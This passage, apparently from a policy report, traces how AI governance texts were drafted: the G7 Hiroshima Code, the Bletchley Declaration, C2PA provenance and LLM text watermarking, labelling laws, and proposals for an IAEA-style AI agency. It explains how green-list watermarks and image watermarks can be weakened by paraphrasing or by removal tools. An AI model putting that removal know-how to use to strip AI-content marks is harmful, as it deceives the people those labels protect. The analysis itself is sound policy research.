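All eight commitments reappear, often nearly word for word. The most telling match is a qualification to the instruction that developers test for hacking abilities. Both texts add that such abilities could also be useful for defence and "might be appropriate to include in a system". Two groups of officials are very unlikely to have written this independently.

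The public evidence better supports the view that the shared wording passed directly from the White House commitments to the G7 Code, though some of it could have started in the transatlantic draft and entered both texts from there. In July the White House had promised to work with allies on an international code. In October Inflection AI, one of the companies that had made the commitments, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the Code built on them.

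The self-replication test that ARC had run on GPT-4 very probably led, through the July commitments, to the clause on self-replication in the G7 governments' request to developers everywhere. The G7 added models that train other models to that clause. It also added threats to democracy and chain reactions that could affect "an entire city".

The OECD contributed less to the clauses, but some of their wording comes from its Principles. Under the first action, developers should make "datasets, processes, and decisions" traceable, and the ninth repeats the Principles' call for "responsible stewardship" of trustworthy AI. European officials probably edited the draft too, since it refers several times to placing systems "on the market", the usual term in EU product law.

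The G7 made the commitments broader and looser. The July promises mostly applied only to models more powerful than any already released, while the Code covers "the most advanced AI systems" without defining them and asks for precautions throughout a system's life. It covers nuclear weapons as well as biological and chemical ones. But the G7 attached "as appropriate" or a similar phrase to many of the requests, and no company had to sign. The Code calls systems that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights "not acceptable", but it gives no way to measure a substantial risk and no point at which a developer should stop.

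### Why agreement took five months

The G7 finished its code of conduct just over five months after the Hiroshima summit. The OECD had taken a year to develop its Principles, and the EU took more than three years to go from proposing the AI Act to adopting it.

The OECD's Principles were not binding either, so the absence of binding duties does not fully explain the difference. The OECD had to write a new text and get 36 members to accept it, whereas the G7 had to satisfy only seven countries and the EU. G7 officials already met regularly, could give the survey to the OECD's staff, and from July had a detailed American text that leading companies had accepted. On the tests of readiness, the Code had usable text and a body to do the work, and it needed no legal authority, but it still lacked a way to measure compliance.

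A binding Code would have required the governments to settle their dispute over how strictly to regulate AI. Reuters, in a report carried by Rappler, contrasted the EU's "hard-hitting" AI Act with the more hands-off approach of Japan and the United States. The Code lets each jurisdiction apply the actions in its own way, so neither side had to give up its policy.

Lawyers and academics disagreed about how much the agreement mattered. Arnold & Porter's *The Illusion of International Consensus* (2024) argued that the American and European approaches were hard to reconcile beyond high-level principles. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, saw the wider policy package that ministers endorsed in December 2023 as a promising sign of international alignment. The Code gives some support to both views. Its clauses on testing and security are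 more specific than "high-level principles" suggests, but the governments agreed only on what a responsible developer should do, not on whether to require it.

### What companies have reported

In the Code, the G7 governments promised to develop ways of monitoring whether organisations followed it. Ministers repeated the promise at Trento in Italy in March 2024, and the OECD piloted a reporting framework that summer and opened it on 7 February 2025, fifteen months after the Code. Thirteen companies had agreed to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*.

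Organisations answered 39 questions about their practices, and the OECD published the answers. It had 19 reports by the beginning of May and 25 by the end of the year. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), named after the Hiroshima AI Process, covers the first 24. Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. Eighteen of the organisations were large, and three had fewer than ten employees. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. One company, TELUS Digital, marked several sections as not applicable because it did not deploy advanced AI systems.

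Bogen and colleagues found most answers general and hard to verify. Companies described their red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and often did not separate what they already did from what they planned. Some of the best-known developers mainly linked to documents they had already published, which they could later change. Part of the problem was that many questions asked only whether an organisation did something. Seventeen organisations were on the task force that helped design the framework, and fewer than half of them filed a report.

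Nobody checks the reports against a company's conduct. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* states that organisations attest to the accuracy of their own answers. The reports may still help a business choose an AI supplier, or help a company find gaps in its own procedures as it fills in the form, but they are poor evidence of whether a frontier model is safe.

The OECD launched a simpler version on 28 May 2026, alongside a G7 ministers' meeting in Paris, and opened it more widely to small firms and to companies that use AI systems without developing them. OECD (2026) said that more than 50 companies had pledged to report. The OECD received 31 reports between June and September, according to its *Inside AI risk management*. Adding these to the 25 from 2025 could count some organisations twice, because organisations are supposed to file again every year. The Hiroshima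 process's Friends Group, made up of governments that support the process's aims, had grown to 57 countries and one region by January 2026.

The new form combines tick-boxes with written answers, which makes omissions easier to see. It also asks about AI agents, which the 2023 Code did not mention. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or use agents, and that 20 of those reported specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other software that an agent can reach. The OECD will analyse the reports it receives by 15 January 2027.

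## The Bletchley Declaration

On 1 November 2023, two days after the G7 leaders welcomed their code for AI developers, China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed a statement about the risks of AI. New Zealand joined a year later. The statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), is political and imposes no legal duties.

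Officials had about eight weeks to write the Bletchley Declaration. Britain opened formal talks with other governments in early September and announced the finished text as the summit began. Much of the wording came from documents that many of the same governments had already approved.

### Passages from the G20

The Declaration begins with general support for AI that is safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". This vocabulary resembles that of the OECD Principles, from which the G20 had drawn its own principles in 2019. In Osaka that year, the G20 leaders wrote that they wanted to "foster public trust and confidence in AI technologies and fully realize their potential", and the Declaration repeats the phrase almost word for word.

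The drafters took more from the declaration that G20 leaders issued in New Delhi on 9 September 2023. It lists subjects that governments must address to make AI responsible, including "fairness, accountability, regulation, safety, appropriate human oversight, ethics". The Bletchley text has the whole list in the same order, with "biases" changed to "bias mitigation". Regulation is an odd item between accountability and safety, because it is a means of achieving the others. Two groups of drafters are very unlikely to have put it there independently.

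Both texts also favour a "pro-innovation" approach that maximises the benefits of AI and takes account of its risks. The leaders in New Delhi promised to pursue this approach, while the governments at Bletchley agreed only that countries should consider its importance.

Reusing these passages probably made it easier for China to sign. Fifteen of the 28 countries at Bletchley, including China, belong to the G20, as does the European Union, so they had accepted much the same wording less than two months earlier. The passages also required little. The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) gives all 20 members it assessed, including Russia, full marks for keeping their promise to promote cooperation and further discussion on AI.

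### Which models count as frontier AI

Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November that the meaning of "frontier AI" had been contentious before the negotiations. At least two definitions were already in circulation.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, the July 2023 paper that gave 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold, applied the term "frontier AI" to "highly capable foundation models" that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, traces much of the summit's focus to that paper. Later in July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body with its own definition. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023) defines frontier models as large models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and exceed the capabilities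 of the most advanced existing models.

British officials seem to have combined the two. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the event, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed" the capabilities of today's most advanced models. The government acknowledged building on definitions from companies and civil society, and its wording is closest to the companies'. The Declaration keeps almost all of the British definition and adds some narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task.

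| Definition | Includes the best existing models? | Requires dangerous abilities? | Includes narrow AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Regulation*, July 2023 | If they are dangerous | Yes | No |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | No | No | No |
| British introduction to the summit | Yes | No | No, though the summit would discuss some |
| Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Only for narrow AI | If it could cause harm |

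Read literally, the companies' definition excluded GPT-4 once it was on the market, because no model can exceed itself. The British version included GPT-4 by changing "exceed" to "match or exceed".

The definition is less clear about which narrow AI systems it includes. British officials were thinking of systems such as models for bioengineering, an example given in *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the summit. But the Declaration also seems to require these systems to match today's most advanced models, and there is no obvious way to compare a protein-design program with a chatbot. The governments set no compute threshold or other measure, so they could agree on the definition without deciding which models it covered.

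### "Serious, even catastrophic, harm"

The Declaration's best-known sentence warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. The source of the phrase is unclear. It resembles the language of AI safety researchers, and leaders of two signatories had recently quoted the May statement on the risk of extinction: von der Leyen (2023), president of the European Commission, in her September *2023 State of the Union Address*, and Sunak (2023) in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, a week before the summit. But this is weak evidence of borrowing, because the Declaration does not mention extinction and people also use "catastrophic" about floods and financial crashes.

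There is better evidence for where the risks named by the governments came from. The governments were worried about deliberate misuse and about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The British introduction had already made misuse and loss of control the two subjects of the summit, and its first examples of misuse were biological and cyber attacks. Britain, as host, therefore very probably supplied this part. "Alignment" is a term from AI safety research, and Paul Christiano and Yoshua Bengio were among the eight experts who commented on the British discussion paper.

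The reviewers also included Sara Hooker, who later criticised compute thresholds. The paper called a catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". The governments omitted this reservation but kept some caution by referring to "potential" harm. At the summit, participants in the discussion of misuse concluded that GPT-4 and its equivalents made it slightly easier for unsophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design weapons, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023).

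### The work that governments agreed to do

The governments agreed to identify the risks that concerned them all and to build a shared scientific understanding of them, as part of a wider "global approach to understanding the impact of AI in our societies". The same phrase had appeared in von der Leyen's speech seven weeks earlier. Clifford said his team had spent a lot of time with the European Commission before the summit, so the phrase almost certainly came from the Commission.

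Each country would also develop its own policies according to risk, including more openness from developers, ways to measure and test models, and more expertise in government. The list resembles the July commitments to the White House and the work of the British taskforce, but no distinctive phrase links it to either. The Bletchley Declaration also encouraged developers to be open about their plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities". A responsible scaling policy would satisfy that request, but a much weaker document would too.

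The governments added that their approaches might differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The European Union could sign this while it finished the AI Act, and so could Sunak, who had said in his October speech that Britain would not "rush to regulate".

### China's place at the summit

Before the summit, Sunak had argued that any serious AI strategy had to include at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Afterwards, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, said that China's signature had proved wrong both those who opposed inviting it and those who thought it would never agree. The signature did show that rival governments could describe the risks together. In one answer to MPs, Clifford called China's agreement a huge step forward but said that the text had to stay "relatively high-level".

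Clifford said big questions remained on three subjects. One was open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. Supporters value their transparency and do not want a few American companies to control the technology. Opponents reply that a developer cannot take back a dangerous model after publishing it. The Declaration does not mention open-source models.

Governments also disagreed about whether "safety" included bias and unequal economic effects. The Bletchley Declaration deals with this by mentioning a very wide range of concerns and singling out frontier AI for particular attention. There was also a division between the few countries whose companies build the largest models and the many that can only use them. The declaration supports help for developing countries but does not address market concentration.

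On the first day, all the countries discussed the risks together. On the second day, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, led a discussion among ministers from all 28 countries, including China, while Sunak chaired a separate meeting of allies and companies about testing models before release.

Clifford attributed China's absence from Sunak's meeting to security and separate markets, not to a dispute. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) supports his view that there was no dispute. Only ten countries and the European Union took part, and the 18 countries that did not included India, Brazil and Israel as well as China, so the organisers had not singled China out. Clifford hoped that Chinese and Western testing standards might become more alike over time, even if the two sides never tested models together.

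### A climate panel for AI

The main result of the ministers' meeting was an agreement to produce a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. Its model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that summarises climate research for governments.

The comparison was not new. In 2018 France and Canada had proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the IPCC, and their plan led to the Global Partnership on AI. Several people revived the idea shortly before Bletchley:

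| Date in 2023 | Proposal |
|---|---|
| 13 September | Von der Leyen calls for a body like the IPCC to study the risks and benefits of AI |
| 19 October | Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Inflection AI, publishes an article calling for an AI equivalent of the IPCC |
| 26 October | Sunak says he will propose an expert panel and a report to the summit |
| 27 October | Suleyman, Jason Matheny of RAND, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and four others publish a plan for an International Panel on AI Safety |

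Suleyman's article was *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023), and the longer plan, which he wrote with Cuéllar and colleagues, was *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (2023). The plan came out a day after Sunak's speech, so its publication cannot have prompted his proposal, although some of its authors could have talked to officials beforehand. Von der Leyen's speech is a more likely source because she led one of the signatories and British officials were already negotiating with her staff. But by October the comparison with the IPCC was so common that Sunak's advisers could have found it almost anywhere.

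Governments adopted a much smaller plan than the panel Suleyman and colleagues wanted. That panel would have been a permanent, independent organisation with its own funding, and would have assessed AI repeatedly and developed international benchmarks. The governments agreed to a single report that would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. Bengio would chair it, the governments would nominate experts, and a small staff in a British ministry would provide support.

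Clifford was careful about the climate analogy. The IPCC can draw on decades of climate science, but Trager (2024) warned in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that a similar commission for frontier AI would struggle because there was so little research to assess. AI was also changing much faster. When an MP asked whether a report from 28 countries would be out of date by the time it appeared, Clifford replied that this was why the next summit would be only six months away. He thought United Nations processes usually took too long. Keeping the project small let Bengio start without waiting for governments to design an institution.

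An interim version appeared in May 2024, in time for the next summit, and the first full International AI Safety Report followed in January 2025. In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Rachovitsa describes it as the work of 100 experts, with an advisory panel from the United Nations, the European Union, the OECD and 30 countries, including China and the United States. The report divided the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and harm to society as a whole, such as job losses. It classed loss of control as a malfunction, alongside bias and unreliability. Bengio also chaired the second edition, which came out in February 2026.

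### Distant risks and large companies

Critics thought the summit gave too much weight to speculative dangers and to the companies that built the models. *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023) quotes Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, who saw "complete industry capture of this conversation". Vidushi Marda, a delegate based in Bangalore, asked why most of the civil society groups came from Britain and the United States. She added that even people in the room found most of the important decisions opaque.

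The organisers rejected the division between distant and present risks. Clifford said that much more powerful models could arrive within a year. He also described a demonstration at the summit in which a model gave less ambitious career or life advice when given hints that the user was working class. His colleague Emran Mian, a senior civil servant, said reports of a split between civil society and the companies were "massively oversold". The government had arranged four events beforehand with bodies such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute, but limited the summit to about 100 people.

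The critics were right about the original plan, since the British introduction had said other international bodies were better places to deal with misinformation, bias and mass automation. By November the agenda was broader, and Kak welcomed what she saw as a late change to include nearer-term harm.

The definition of frontier AI closely resembles the companies' own, which gives some support to her charge of industry capture. But the British revision extended the definition to models the companies were already selling, and the signatories said frontier developers had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. The stronger complaint is that the governments imposed no duty to go with that responsibility.

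### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The governments met again in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to write policies for managing severe risks. The European Union and the leaders of the ten countries that had joined Sunak's testing meeting signed the Seoul Declaration, which included innovation and inclusivity alongside safety as aims for AI policy.

The emphasis changed much more in Paris in February 2025. The French hosts called their meeting the AI Action Summit. Whittlestone recalls in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit he had not come to talk about AI safety. The closing statement was about inclusive and sustainable AI. It praised the safety work at Bletchley and Seoul but did not repeat the warning of catastrophic harm.

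China signed the Paris statement, while Britain and the United States refused. Rachovitsa sees the refusal as part of a British turn away from safety to match American priorities. The British government said the text was unclear about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. This is plausible, since the Paris text had less on security than the one Britain had drafted in 2023. But Britain removed "safety" from the name of its institute the same week, which fits Rachovitsa's account better.

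In February 2026 India hosted the next meeting in New Delhi, called the AI Impact Summit, with more emphasis on economic development and access to AI. The general language about trustworthy and inclusive AI stayed in place through these changes, as it had through several earlier G20 meetings. The Declaration's more unusual concerns, such as losing control of frontier models, moved largely into Bengio's reports and the work of the national institutes. Cooperation between those institutes has also weakened. According to Rachovitsa, the United States did not take part in their network's second and third joint tests.

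## Watermarking and content provenance

The governments at Bletchley said little about deceptive content, but convincing fakes were already circulating. On 22 May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter and briefly pushed down American share prices. That July, seven companies promised the White House they would help people recognise AI-generated pictures and sound. Biden's order and the G7 Code also covered this in October.

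*Content provenance* is a record attached to a file that shows where the file came from and how people edited it. A *watermark* is a signal hidden in the content itself that a detector can find. By 2023 companies had a detailed standard for provenance, but watermarking AI text was still mostly a research subject.

### How a signed record works

The main provenance standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose labels are called Content Credentials. When a news photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard, the camera's software writes a set of statements, called assertions, such as the camera model and the time. It also computes a cryptographic hash of the image, a short number that works like a fingerprint. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make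 a second image with the same hash.

The software then gathers the statements and the hash into a claim and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. A certificate links the public key to a named company, much as a website's certificate links a key to the site's owner. C2PA's *Content Credentials* uses the term "manifest" for the assertions, claim and signature together. The manifest is usually stored inside the image file.

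A viewer's software recalculates the photograph's hash. If someone has retouched the photograph, the new hash doesn't match the signed one, and if someone has rewritten the statements, the signature check fails. An honest editor who crops the photograph adds a second manifest that refers to the first, so the history grows with each edit.

A valid signature shows who vouches for a file, but the scene it shows may still be staged. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) says that some supporters of the standard have oversold it, since its designers never meant it to establish authenticity. The hash can also leave out part of the file, so someone could alter that part without triggering a warning. The certificates are also only as reliable as the devices that use them. In September 2025, Nikon revoked certificates for one of its cameras after a user got the camera to sign a picture it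 had not taken.

A simpler failure, and the most common, is that the manifest gets lost. Social media platforms usually compress an uploaded picture and save it as a new file, which removes the manifest. Taking a screenshot also removes it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reported that videos from OpenAI's Sora kept their credentials when saved with the download button but lost them when saved with the browser's "Save as" command. A copy without its manifest looks like any file that never had one, including most genuine photographs, so a missing manifest is not evidence that a file is real or fake.

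A watermark can partly make up for a manifest lost in copying. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) explains that a watermark carries less information than a manifest but is more likely to survive, so software can use it to find a fuller record stored elsewhere.

### How a text watermark works

Provenance data is of little use for ordinary text, because it is lost when someone copies and pastes the words. In January 2023, *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues) proposed hiding a signal in the choice of words.

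A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Under the proposed method, software hashes the previous token and uses the result to seed a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list". The same previous token always produces the same lists, so a detector can reconstruct them later. The software then adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token before the model chooses the next one.

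Setting δ = 2 multiplies the probability of each green token relative to each red one by e^2 ≈ 7.4. If two words were equally likely and only one is green, the model picks the green one about 88% of the time. But if the model gave a red word a 99.9% probability, such as "Obama" after "Barack", that word keeps a probability of at least 99.3%. The watermark therefore does little damage to the text where only one word makes sense, but it also leaves almost no signal there.

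To check a passage, a detector counts the green tokens. It needs the hash function and the random number generator, but not the model. If the green list contains a fraction γ of the vocabulary, a person who knows nothing about the lists will use about γT green tokens in a text of T tokens. The detector measures how far the actual count, G, exceeds that:

z = (G − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

One of the paper's examples has 36 tokens, 28 of them green, with a quarter of the vocabulary on the green list. Chance would produce about 9, so

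z = (28 − 9) ÷ √(36 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 7.3

Kirchenbauer and colleagues put the probability of this happening by chance at about 6 × 10^−14. They used a bell-curve approximation, which is poor for such an extreme result in a short text. Adding up the exact probabilities gives about 5 × 10^−11, or one in 20 billion, which is still small enough to support the conclusion.

"A Watermark for Large Language Models" suggested declaring a text watermarked when z is above 4. That threshold would wrongly flag about 3 human texts in 100,000, or about 30 students if a school system checked a million honest essays. In a test on 200-token passages, the method caught 98.4% of the watermarked ones. Most of those it missed were predictable passages, typically ones the model had memorised from human writing.

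Removing the signal takes some work. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a strict version of the watermark makes all 1,000 tokens of a text green. Each token determines the lists for the next, so an attacker who changes 200 tokens can turn at most 400 red, and the detector still gets

z = (600 − 500) ÷ √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 6.3

The attacker would have to change about a quarter of the text. That is a lot of editing by hand, but another language model can paraphrase the whole text in seconds. A follow-up paper, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), found that traces of the watermark often survive paraphrasing. After people had thoroughly rewritten a text, however, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to find them. Many student answers and nearly all social media posts are shorter than that.

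The scheme also depends on the developer's cooperation. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the watermark out.

### From news photographs to AI policy

Adobe announced its Content Authenticity Initiative in November 2019 with the *New York Times* and Twitter, mainly so that photographers and other creators could attach their names and editing history to their work. The BBC and Microsoft developed Project Origin with other news organisations at about the same time, so that audiences could check that a news video came from the broadcaster whose logo it carried.

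In February 2021 Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded C2PA to combine the two efforts in one technical standard. C2PA published the first version in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT was released. It acknowledges both projects in its specification, which makes the standard's origins unusually clear. It also mentions there that regulators might one day use the standard.

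The founders wanted to prove that material was genuine, while governments in 2023 mostly wanted to reveal when it was artificial. The same manifest can do both, but someone spreading a fake wants to remove the credentials, whereas a photographer wants them to stay on the picture.

In the fifth of the July 2023 commitments, companies promised to develop "provenance, watermarking, or both" for AI-generated audio and visual content, along with tools for checking whether their own systems had made a given piece of content. Microsoft made this promise in July, and Adobe did so later. Both companies helped found C2PA, an industry coalition, and the commitment uses its specialised term "provenance". The coalition is therefore the most likely source of the provenance half of the promise, though no public draft shows who proposed it.

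The commitment did not cover text. The G7 governments later asked for ways to identify AI-generated "content" in general, but only "where technically feasible".

Section 4.5 of the Biden administration's October 2023 order gave the Commerce Secretary 240 days to report on methods of authenticating, labelling and detecting content, and another 180 days to write guidance. The White House budget office then had 180 days to tell federal agencies how to label and authenticate their own publications, but the administration did not require any company to label anything. If officials had used all 600 days, they would have finished in June 2025. NIST published the report in November 2024, and Trump revoked the order two months later.

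The plan for government publications was the closest to Project Origin's purpose, since it would have helped the public tell real announcements from forgeries. The order also defined a watermark as information that is "typically difficult to remove", which excludes Content Credentials.

China had gone further before any of these texts existed. Its rules on "deep synthesis", a term that covers AI-generated text as well as faces, voices and video, took effect on 10 January 2023. They required providers to put technical marks in the content they generated and add a conspicuous label if it might mislead the public, and they prohibited anyone from removing the labels. Chinese regulators already had the legal power to impose such duties on internet companies, while the White House was relying on promises. Labelling is such an obvious idea that the resemblance doesn't suggest the Americans copied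 it.

### A standard without a text detector

Content provenance was one of the proposals most ready to adopt in 2023. It had a published standard, an industry body to maintain it, and free software that anyone could use to check a file. The first consumer camera to support the standard, Leica's M11-P, went on sale that October, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Worry about fakes in the 2024 elections gave politicians a reason to act quickly.

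The July promise covered what companies' AI systems produced, but not what their social media platforms did with uploads. Google and Meta could therefore attach a provenance record to a picture in one product and delete the record in another without breaking the promise.

There was no reliable detector for AI-written text. On 20 July 2023, the day before the White House announced the commitments, OpenAI withdrew its own text detector because of its low accuracy. By the company's figures, it had recognised 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. If 20 students in a group of 100 had used AI, it would have flagged about five of them and about seven of the 80 who had not. Fortune (2023) reported that month on the writer Janelle Shane, who found that detection tools rated AI rewrites of her book as more likely to be human-written than her original text.

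Such detectors guess from style, which is much harder than looking for a deliberate signal, though some commercial ones have since become far more accurate. Companies also had commercial reasons not to add a signal. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had held back a text watermark that had been ready for about a year, partly because nearly a third of the ChatGPT users it surveyed said they would use ChatGPT less if it had one. Google did deploy a text watermark in its Gemini chatbot, so the technique can work at scale.

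### How often the marks survive

Image watermarks are harder to remove than metadata, but they can be removed. In 2025 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo published UnMarker, a program that removes them without access to the detector. Afterwards, even the most resistant watermark they tested was detectable only 43% of the time. Casual attempts do less damage. In tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, Gemini recognised Google's own images every time after the testers had removed watermarks from them. However, NewsGuard ran only five tests, and the testers had probably removed only the visible marks and left the hidden one in place.

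Provenance data does much worse on social media. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters posted a Sora video with valid Content Credentials to eight platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and only in a description they had to click to see. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of the eight, sit on C2PA's steering committee.

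A platform could in principle use the credentials to label the post before discarding them. To test for labels, the publication Indicator published 516 AI-generated posts on five platforms in October 2025, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 (33%). Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105.

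One problem is that companies write the information in different places. Meta's image generator uses an older metadata field from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), Instagram, which Meta also owns, recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not check that field.

These audits used mainstream tools, most of which try to mark their output. Someone who wanted to deceive voters could choose a tool that adds no mark, so the results probably overstate how well labels would work against deliberate deception.

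### Labelling becomes law

| | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Labelling measures of 2025 | AI Act, Article 50 | AI Transparency Act |
| In force | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026; for marking by older systems, 2 December 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Hidden mark | Metadata; watermark encouraged | Required in a machine-readable form | Required |
| Visible label | If content might mislead the public | For deepfakes and some published text | Provider must offer the option |
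| AI-generated text | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Duties of platforms | Check uploads for marks | None in Article 50 | Look for provenance data from January 2027 |

China's newer rules require platforms to label a post as AI-generated if they find the required metadata, as "possibly" AI-generated if they find none but the user declares the content to be artificial, and as suspected if they only detect signs of AI. The last two labels cover posts that have lost their metadata. A user can ask a provider for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record of the request for at least six months.

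The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required people to disclose deepfakes. Later in the negotiations, legislators added a duty on developers to mark their systems' output. Article 50(2) requires the marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, gave systems already on the market four more months to comply, until 2 December. The Council of the EU (2026) justified the extension as time to adapt without disrupting the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026).

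The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out one way to comply. The experts who drafted it accepted that no single technique is good enough in most cases, so signatories must generally use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Ordinary text cannot carry metadata, so the code requires only a watermark for text, and only in passages longer than 200 tokens. According to the code, even these watermarks may be less reliable than those in very long texts, and companies may restrict the text detector to verified experts. The European Union has thus legally required the kind of marking that the White House left out in 2023, although no one had fully solved the technical problem.

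Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signing the code is voluntary, but a company that chooses another method has to show that that method is adequate. According to the European Commission, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detection work across companies. Writing for Google, Massin reported in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (2026) that the company had already begun sharing its SynthID watermark with OpenAI, Nvidia, Apple and others.

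California's law requires AI services with more than a million monthly users to offer a free tool that checks whether their system made a picture, video or recording. The state legislature postponed the law's start from January to August 2026 and added duties for platforms and, from 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices, according to CalMatters.

The Californian law also influenced the European code. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office, quotes the chairs of the group that wrote the code's marking rules as saying the law had been "instrumental" in helping them define and negotiate those rules. Becker wrote the law and benefits from the praise, but the chairs had no obvious reason to credit someone else's work. David Evan Harris, who helped draft the Californian act, also sat on the European working group.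 The law could not have influenced Article 50 itself, which the EU adopted three months before California's governor signed the original act in September 2024.

Compliance was poor at first. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, published in August 2026, examined 13 companies with enough users to fall under California's law. Seven had no dedicated public detector, according to Compliance Week. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own AI tool.

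## An international agency for AI and the missing means of verification

Journalists checked whether companies were obeying California's labelling law by running test images through the companies' detectors. It is much harder for one country to check whether another is secretly training a dangerous model. In 2023 several prominent people called for an international agency that could do this, but governments did not create one. The proposed model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons.

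### Three calls in three weeks

On 22 May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* argued that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for AI systems far more capable than any that existed. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wanted the agency to cover every project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how developers released their models. Companies would first adopt some of the rules voluntarily, and individual countries would follow.

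The three thought that tracking compute and energy use would help, but they did not say how an inspector would recognise a violation. They also wanted to leave existing models alone, so the plan would have put little burden on OpenAI at the time. As an alternative to a joint government project, they suggested a yearly limit on how fast frontier AI could improve, similar to the limits that Altman and Brockman later proposed in November 2026.

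António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said on 12 June that he would favour an agency "inspired by what the International Atomic Energy Agency is today", as VOA reported. Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023) described him as backing a proposal from AI executives. OpenAI is therefore a likely source of the idea, although comparing AI to nuclear weapons was already common. Guterres could not create the agency himself, because governments would have to agree to it.

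A day later Blair and Hague published their plan for Sentinel, the British laboratory that they hoped would become, within five years, the "brain" of an international regulator much like the IAEA. Of the three calls, only theirs had a timetable and a first institution to build.

### How the nuclear agency works

Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty promise not to acquire any. They declare to the IAEA how much nuclear material they have and where it is. Each facility submits an itemised list of the type, quantity, form and location of its material, as Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains. Inspectors visit, take their own measurements and calculate whether anything is missing:

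missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg, ships 90 kg and ends with 509 kg, then 1 kg is unaccounted for. The agency treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb, so inspectors can judge how serious a shortfall is. Between visits, cameras record what happens in sensitive areas, and seals on containers show whether anyone has opened them.

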